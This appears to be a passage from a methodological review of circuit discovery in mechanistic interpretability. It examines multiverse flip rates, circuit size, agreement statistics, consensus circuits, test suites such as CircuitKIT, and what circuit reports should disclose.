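Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, that the frequency of a result depends on which options the researcher includes and how many combinations use each one. Adding five variants of one metric would make the claim that metric most often supports more common without providing any new evidence for it. A modal share of 41.1% therefore does not mean that the most common claim has a 41.1% chance of being true.

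Mahale also reports a median edge overlap (Jaccard index) of 4% and describes the circuits as nearly disjoint. This description is too strong, because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. Given the number of circuits at each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in 47% of pairs, which limits their overlap to 4% even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller. So if the median covers all pairs, most of the pairs that could overlap by more than 4% must do so.

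### The metric and the size of the circuit

Of the seven choices, the metric had the most influence on the claim. When Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 59.4%. If analysts agreed on a metric, they would therefore disagree less often, but still more than half the time.

Circuit size made a much bigger difference. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was only about 27%, still above the threshold Mahale had registered. The threshold rule determined size, which was not one of the seven choices and varied mainly with the ablation and the method of corruption. This fits Miller and colleagues' point that the ablation determines how much of the computation a circuit has to supply.

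About 79% of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes, and in about 85% of those pairs the two claims differ. Because each claim includes a size class, some of them differ only in that respect. Two analysts might agree about the layers and still count as disagreeing because their ablations required different numbers of edges.

### Why random circuits looked more stable

Mahale also applied the rule to random circuits of the same sizes. At fixed size, discovered circuits gave more consistent claims than random ones, with flip rates of 0.27 and 0.42. Over all pairs, discovered circuits appeared less consistent, with a flip rate of 0.73 compared with 0.68 for random circuits.

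| Edges | Circuits | Flip rate: discovered | Flip rate: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Large random circuits are stable simply because a thousand edges drawn at random are spread over the layers in nearly the same proportions every time, so the rule always returns the same claim. Ten random edges may fall mostly in the early layers or mostly in the late ones, so the claim can change from one draw to the next. The agreement among large random circuits lowers the flip rate for random circuits overall, which is why they look more stable than discovered circuits when all sizes are pooled.

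The fixed-size result also needs caution, because more than half of the equal-size pairs it averages over are pairs of ten-edge circuits. A size with many circuits contributes far more pairs than one with few. Without the ten-edge pairs, the averages would be 0.07 for discovered circuits and 0.08 for random ones, and the advantage of discovery would almost disappear.

The results at each circuit size are more informative than either average. Claims from discovered circuits were more consistent than claims from random ones up to 200 edges, and less consistent between 500 and 2,000. The IOI circuit that Geng and colleagues tested has 963 edges, which is in the range where claims from discovered circuits disagreed about half of the time and claims from random ones rarely or never did. At 5,000 edges and above, every circuit of a given size led to the same claim. This was also true of random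 circuits, so the agreement is not evidence that the methods had found the mechanism.

### Whether the circuits make the same errors

Circuits with different edges might still behave alike. To check, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit answered correctly. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa:

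κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the circuits agree on every prompt and 0 if they agree only as often as circuits with unrelated errors would. The measured kappa was 0.015.

The largest circuits show why raw agreement can mislead. They agreed on about 92% of prompts, but each was right on about 95%. If two such circuits made their errors independently, both would be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of prompts and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They would agree on 90.5% of prompts without having anything in common except their accuracy. (The rounded figures give a kappa of about 0.16, while Mahale reports values between 0.016 and 0.047 at the individual sizes. Rounding could explain the difference, because an agreement of 0.915 and an accuracy of 0.955 would give a kappa of about 0.01.)

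Mahale concludes that the discovery methods are not choosing between behaviourally identical circuits. The near-zero kappa supports this in a narrow sense, since where one circuit fails barely predicts where another will. It is much weaker evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, so most of the errors of a circuit with 95% accuracy probably come from what the circuit lacks or from the replacement values. Two circuits could share the main mechanism but lack different supporting edges, and therefore fail on different prompts. Testing a single circuit twice with different corrupted prompts would help. If the kappa between those two runs were also close to zero, the low kappa between circuits would be little evidence that their mechanisms differ.

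The smallest circuits, with ten edges, had an accuracy of about 51%, close to what guessing between the two names would give. Circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whichever edges they contain. Ten-edge circuits account for a third of all the claims, so apparently many of Mahale's specifications produce circuits that cannot perform the behaviour they are meant to explain.

An analyst may choose every setting for a good reason and still get a circuit too poor to report, and including such circuits affects the flip rate. Short and colleagues suggest that researchers can test whether each analysis meets a minimum standard on the data before including it. For circuits, that standard could be a minimum accuracy on the task, which Mahale's threshold rule evidently did not guarantee. The flip rate among only the circuits that perform well would be more relevant to the original question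 about two competent analysts.

Mahale also predicted that claims would vary more than behaviour. In the pooled data, claims differed in 73% of pairs, while the circuits' results on individual prompts differed 40% of the time. This gap of 33 percentage points was well above the registered minimum of 10. Among circuits of the same size, however, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six, behaviour varied more than claims. Mahale reports both findings and warns that the pooled one alone would be misleading.

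### Different edges and the same computation

The kappa result was partly a reply to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which found that circuits for rare and common words had different edges but did the same computation. The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. Mahale studied name completion in GPT-2 small and varied the analytic settings. The earlier study varied the words in a copying task, using Pythia models and keeping the settings fixed for each model.

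The quality of the circuits also differs. The copying circuits came from ACDC, and those in models with at least 160 million parameters each kept at least 80% of their model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits came from EAP-based methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoided those methods for its main analysis because they score each edge separately and may keep edges that do not connect into a working circuit. A ten-edge circuit is especially likely to have this problem on the IOI task, where several groups of heads must pass information to one another.

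Both results could therefore be right, because repeated searches with one good set of settings may find interchangeable circuits, while a wide range of settings produces circuits of very different size and quality. One could test this by taking only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid and checking whether edges from one improve another, as the copying study did.

Other work also suggests that the same behaviour can have several good circuits. The small networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had several valid explanations, like the XOR network. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026) searches for alternatives by penalising circuits for sharing edges. It reports that a single task can have several structurally distinct circuits that are all faithful, sparse and complete. If this is true of the IOI task, two analysts who place the behaviour in different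 layers may both have found a working circuit, but each would be wrong to claim that the behaviour takes place only in those layers.

### Keeping the edges that survive

A researcher can combine several specifications and keep what they have in common. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) scores a model's connections once, then prunes the resulting graph under several configurations. Each edge's stability score is the share of configurations that keep it, and the final circuit contains only the edges kept by all of them.

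*CIRCUS* reports that, in tests on Gemma and Llama models, this consensus circuit was 28 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs but retained 86% of the full graph's causal influence. This suggests that a small set of edges accounts for most of the causal influence in the graphs Parekh examined.

The consensus is stronger evidence the more the configurations differ. If they differed only in where they cut off a single ranked list, the edges that survived every cut-off would be the circuit from the strictest one. Because all the configurations start from the same scores, comparing them cannot reveal disagreements that arise earlier, such as those caused by the choice of metric, which had the largest influence on Mahale's claims. A consensus over Mahale's whole grid would be a harder test. But it could contain at most ten edges, because many of the circuits have only ten, so a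 researcher would first have to fix the circuit size or exclude the circuits that fail the task.

### Defensible settings that ask different questions

Short and colleagues distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if a researcher could justify it on its own. Two analyses are equivalent if, by a criterion chosen in advance, they measure the same thing closely enough to be interchangeable. In a memory test, for example, the share of correct answers and a score corrected for guessing habits are both defensible but not equivalent, because the first measures overall performance and the second measures sensitivity.

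Mahale's options are defensible in that they come from published implementations, but many are not equivalent. For example, zero and resample ablation measure different things about the IOI circuit. The flip rate counts disagreements of this kind together with those caused by arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

The 73.2% is still relevant. Mahale's result shows that a statement such as "the circuit lies in the early layers" conveys little without the settings, because the reader does not know which question the analyst asked. But it does not show that circuit discovery would be this unstable if analysts had agreed on a precise question. Estimating that would require a smaller grid, limited to settings that test the same claim.

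The overall figure is harder to interpret because some metrics lost more specifications than others, so the surviving metrics do not have equal weight. The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate, from 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because the study has thousands of specifications. The interval does not cover uncertainty about which options belong in the grid, or about other models and tasks.

Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound, because the grid leaves out some defensible options, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation. But adding options can raise or lower a flip rate, and nobody knows which claims the missing ones would support. For example, if ten more analysts joined the invented example and all chose the early layers, the split would be 16, 3 and 1, and the flip rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.35.

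The rule that converts circuits into claims is Mahale's own, and a different rule would give a different flip rate. Merging two layer bands could only lower the rate, while listing every edge would raise it to nearly 100%. Registering the rule in advance prevented Mahale from adjusting it to suit the results, but did not make it less arbitrary. Steegen et al. make the same point about preregistration in psychology.

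All these results come from a single-author preprint on one small model and one task. Mahale checked the calculations thoroughly, using a script that recomputes the main figures from the raw results, but this check cannot show whether the results apply to other models. Mahale plans a replication on Pythia-160m with a grid of 924 cells, compared with 1,320 in the original. It had not been run when the preprint appeared, but Mahale had already registered which results would count as a replication and which as a refutation.

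## What a circuit report should state about its reliability

The proposals for better circuit reports differ mainly in which mistakes they would expose. Some would show whether a score depends on how the researcher measured it. Others would show whether the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts, or whether a second analyst would reach a different conclusion.

### Procedure, resampling and the filing rule

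Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablation procedure exactly and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. They leave most choices open but insist that the test match the circuit's description. A circuit defined by its edges needs edge ablation, and one defined at particular token positions needs ablation at those positions. Wang and colleagues' 87% figure fails this standard, because they described connections between heads but ablated whole nodes. Readers can notice the mismatch if the procedure is described exactly, but they still won't know what the right test would have shown.

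Miller and colleagues also want worst-case results alongside averages. A worst-case figure would have exposed the IOI circuit's failures on ordinary sentences.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating circuit discovery on bootstrap samples and reporting how much the circuit and its error vary. They suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable. If a circuit falls short, researchers would report it with a caveat. They also recommend varying the discovery settings and the intervention, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

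Most circuits in the study that proposed the 0.8 minimum would fall below it. Only one of the eight bootstrap averages given earlier passes, and that circuit has a single edge. The minimum also does not measure quality. A circuit can be fairly stable and still disagree with the model on most prompts, as Llama's circuits for subject-verb agreement did.

Their suggested measure of variation in performance, the coefficient of variation, can also mislead. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so for a given standard deviation, a lower average error makes it larger. In their results, circuits from paraphrased prompts had the lowest average error (0.150) and the highest coefficient of variation (0.134). Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately avoids this problem.

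Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a provider may file a circuit-based claim with a regulator:

1. Declare every analytic choice and its defensible options, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish fixed code that turns a circuit into a claim, without using a language model.
3. Run the analyses and calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
4. File the claim only if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the stated tolerance.
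5. Report both figures, how many analyses each option lost, and results within groups, such as circuits of equal size.

With a tolerance of 0.20, at least 80% of the analyses must agree. Mahale's IOI claim reached 41.1%. Even the coarsest statement in the study, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9%. (The rule presumably requires the filed claim to be the most common one, although step 4 does not spell this out.)

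The rule catches claims that depend on one analyst's settings, but an uninformative claim can still pass. In Mahale's data, all circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, so a provider who declared only those sizes would have a modal share of 100%. Random circuits of those sizes also led to a single claim, so the rule needs a null comparison with random circuits of matching size, which the five steps do not include.

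### CircuitKIT's panel of tests

Seth and colleagues released CircuitKIT in July 2026. The software includes thirteen discovery methods and six core tests, which they call pillars:

- Causal patching scores the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts everywhere else.
- Ablation faithfulness does the same with zeros or averages.
- Stability compares circuits found on different samples, by Jaccard index and rank correlation.
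- Robustness repeats the patching test after changes such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence.
- Baseline comparison uses random circuits and selections by weight size.
- Generalisation scores the circuit on a related task without repeating the search. For the IOI task, this is a version with two-sentence contexts.

An optional seventh test concerns interventions that use a circuit, such as pruning the components it ranks lowest. It combines three quantities into a reliability index:

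RI = 3 / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃)

R₁ is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between component scores from repeated searches. R₂ is the average size of the intervention's effect, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. R₃ is 1 minus the effect's coefficient of variation, with negative values set to 0.

This index is a harmonic mean, so one low value reduces it sharply. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. But R₁ is lenient. If repeated searches rank the components in unrelated orders, ρ is 0 but R₁ is still 0.5, and the index is 0.75 if the other two values are perfect. Readers therefore need all three values as well as the index. Seth and colleagues have defined the index but not yet measured it.

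One study's results show why it reports several tests. The study ran six methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and scored each circuit by normalised faithfulness. It also compared each circuit's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

| Method | Corrupted-prompt activations | Zeros | Published heads found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
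| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP (gradients along an adaptive path) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

EAP-GP ties for first under one ablation and comes second to last under the other. CD-T scores well under both but finds none of the published heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLP blocks, which the published list leaves out, so at most three could have matched a published head. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores for ACDC to their own procedure, which forced ACDC's variable set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

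The two ablations disagreed on other models too. Across six models and two tasks, EAP-IG's circuits all scored at least 0.91 with corrupted-prompt activations, but between 0.24 and 1.00 with zero ablation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a circuit for refusing harmful requests scored 0.85 with corrupted-prompt activations and −2.61 with zero ablation. The negative score, which would have been hidden by cutting scores off at zero, means that the isolated circuit favoured compliance more than the full model does on harmless requests.

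Good faithfulness did not guarantee a useful intervention. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's prunable units and tested it on yes/no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its accuracy when they selected the units with IBCircuit, 57.1% with EAP-IG and 51.9% with random selection. Across ten selection methods, those with higher patching scores tended to retain less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). They caution that this result comes from one model and one task.

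When they stored some components at lower numerical precision instead, the zero-ablation score predicted retained accuracy (a correlation of 0.73, p = 0.031), but the patching score did not. That result is based on nine averages and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the three correlations they tested. In a third study, fine-tuning only the parameters that a circuit ranked highest was no better on average than fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen parameters.

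### Review after publication

A panel of tests helps only if someone checks that researchers ran and interpreted them properly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ACL conference, begins with two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn group operations, which include clock arithmetic. The studies, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

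Bootstrap results might not have exposed this conflict, since each study's results could have been stable under its own method. A third team exposed it by comparing the explanations directly. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform to make this kind of work easier to publish and find. Researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms of particular plots at any time, and would get public credit for them. They cite a LessWrong comment as an example of a valuable result published outside a paper. In it, a researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. Lan and colleagues note that not all such discussions are archived as neatly.

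The platform's users would also debate proposed guidelines and keep revising them, so that professional auditors could consult the arguments. A tracking system built on the platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented medical study in which researchers claim to have found the components that flag possible heart attacks. The auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and prompts, check the corrupted prompts and reproduce the main plots. These steps go well, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors recalculate the effects as logit differences, several supposedly important components have little or negative effect, so they reject the claim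 until someone repeats the study with a better metric.

Lan and colleagues also built a small tool that uses a language model to check written explanations against a ten-item list. A toy IOI explanation passed eight items but failed the two on repeating the search with different seeds and exploring ties during pruning. The tool checks whether an explanation offers evidence, not whether the evidence is correct. They acknowledge that their platform, which has no users yet, would depend on active participation.

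### One protocol or a declared range

Results are easier to compare when reports use a single protocol, like the one in MIB. But if the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, no single ablation is correct for every purpose.

Mahale objects that standardising one choice would not make claims agree. Fixing the ablation, for example, would lower the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.1%. These figures come from fixing one choice at a time. Fixing both the ablation and the way of corrupting prompts might lower the rate much more, because together they explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, compared with 0.7% for the metric, and claims varied far less among circuits of equal size.

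A benchmark needs one protocol, but a report that makes a claim about a model should declare a range of analyses that all test that claim.

### Edges, behaviour and thresholds

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, none of the five models reached a Jaccard index of 0.8 between samples from the same frequency band, yet the circuits performed almost equally well on new prompts. A rule based only on edges would miss this similarity in performance. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the stability of both edges and performance, but their numerical minimum covers only edges. That minimum therefore suits claims about particular edges better than claims that some small circuit can perform the task.

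A fixed minimum is also easier for larger circuits to meet, because random selections overlap more when they include a larger share of the model. The stability scores that Seth and colleagues report for EAP-IG, from 0.80 to 0.92, all meet the 0.8 standard, although they come from only three samples each. Where they give sizes, their circuits keep 70% of the model's components. Two random selections of that size would have an index of about 0.54, compared with less than 0.01 for two random sets of 200 edges in GPT-2 small. An index of 0.8 is therefore a much stronger result for the smaller circuit, so a report should give the value expected by chance next to the measured one.

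The alternative to thresholds is disclosure. *Position* (2026), which audited ten interpretability papers, including the IOI and ACDC studies, argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Disclosure avoids an arbitrary cut-off but leaves the judgement to readers, who may not know whether a score of 0.62 is good. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A regulator needs some threshold to decide whether to accept a filing, but for a research paper, the full results are more useful than a pass mark.

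### The cost of repeating discovery

On GPT-2 small, 100 runs would take about 2.4 hours with EAP-IG and nearly four days with ACDC, based on the times in the CircuitKIT table, which include two evaluation tests. Computing exact edge effects takes far longer. Méloux and colleagues count two forward passes for each edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 386,713 edges, the total would be about 77 million.

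When EAP or EAP-IG averages each edge's score over prompts, a researcher can save the score for each prompt and resample those scores without running the model again. None of these proposals recommends this. For Llama-3.2-1B and 100 prompts, it means storing about 39 million numbers. Measuring how well each resampled circuit performs still requires new forward passes. Resampling saved scores does not work for ACDC, because each deletion depends on the earlier ones.

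Declaring a range of analyses takes more compute. Mahale says the measurement takes little compute relative to the sweep of discovery runs, but a researcher who has found only one circuit must first do that sweep, which took 1,320 runs in Mahale's study. On a large model, it may be more realistic to vary only the metric and the ablation, and to state which other choices remain untested.

### A report on an invented circuit

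Suppose a researcher studies how a model with 20,000 edges chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher uses EAP-IG on 200 prompts to find a circuit of 400 edges, then scores it on 500 new prompts, half with singular subjects. All the results below are invented. In the last column, "synthesis" marks items that combine evidence from earlier studies and do not appear in this form in any of the proposals.

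| Item | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | These 400 edges are enough for the model to choose between "is" and "are" | Miller and colleagues |
| Ablation | All edges outside the circuit, at every token position, carry averages over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | Miller and colleagues |
| Raw logit difference | Model 3.0, circuit 2.7, floor 0.2 | Synthesis |
| Two faithfulness formulas | Recovered share 90%, normalised faithfulness 0.89 | Synthesis |
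| KL divergence | Average 0.40, 99th percentile 2.3 | Lan and colleagues (a second metric) |
| Worst prompts | Logit difference below −1.5 on 1% of prompts | Miller and colleagues |
| Results by type of prompt | Singular 3.2, plural 2.2 (model 3.0 on both) | Synthesis |
| Random circuits of 400 edges | Average 0.3, highest of 100 is 0.9 | Seth and colleagues |
| Another task's circuit, 400 edges | 1.2 | Synthesis |
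| Overlap between 100 bootstrap circuits | Mean Jaccard index 0.62, with 0.01 expected by chance | Méloux and colleagues; the chance value is synthesis |
| Recurring edges | 230 edges appear in at least 95 of the 100 circuits | Synthesis |
| Performance of the bootstrap circuits | Average logit difference 2.6, standard deviation 0.1 | Méloux and colleagues |
| Second ablation: activations from prompts of the opposite number | Circuit 0.9, floor −3.0; recovered share 30%, normalised faithfulness 0.65 | Méloux and colleagues, Seth and colleagues |
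| Random circuits under the second ablation | Average −2.9 | Synthesis |
| Model with the circuit ablated | 1.4 | Lan and colleagues (evidence of necessity) |

### When two lines conflict

The proposals mostly don't say what a reader should do when a report contains conflicting results, so the advice here is also synthesis. The most serious conflict in the invented report is between the two ablations, where the recovered share falls by 60 percentage points but normalised faithfulness falls by only 0.24. Both falls reflect the same loss of 1.8 logits, and the fall in faithfulness looks smaller because the floor dropped too. The raw values show this shared loss, so the question for the reader is why the circuit lost 1.8 logits rather than which formula to worry about.

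The last line of the table suggests that other components also carry information about grammatical number, because the model still has a logit difference of 1.4 with the circuit ablated. Replacing their activations with averages removes that information, whereas replacing them with activations from an opposite prompt makes these components favour the wrong verb. The results therefore support the narrower claim that the circuit is enough when the rest of the model carries no information about number.

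This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. The researcher could take the replacement activations from prompts about "the sheep", which can be singular or plural. If the explanation is right, the circuit should score close to 2.7 again. If it still scores about 0.9, opposing signals are not the main cause, and the original claim remains unresolved. Even then, the circuit far outscores random circuits under both ablations, which is good evidence that its edges carry information relevant to the choice.

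On average, two bootstrap circuits share about 77% of their edges (a Jaccard index of 0.62), and they do the task almost equally well. A reader can therefore believe that a small circuit determines the choice, but should distrust detailed claims about any edge outside the 230 that nearly always recur.

Other conflicts limit the claim's scope. The average shortfall of 0.3 logits combines a surplus of 0.2 on singular prompts with a shortfall of 0.8 on plural ones, so the claim is weaker for plurals. The high KL divergence on some prompts shows that the circuit does not reproduce the model's whole output, but it does not refute a claim about two verbs.

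Averaging these lines into one index would hide the result that matters for a particular use. Readers who want to describe the mechanism should give most weight to the tests that match the wording of the claim. Those who want to prune the model should prune a copy and measure its accuracy, because in Seth and colleagues' pruning study the circuits with better patching scores tended to be worse guides to pruning.
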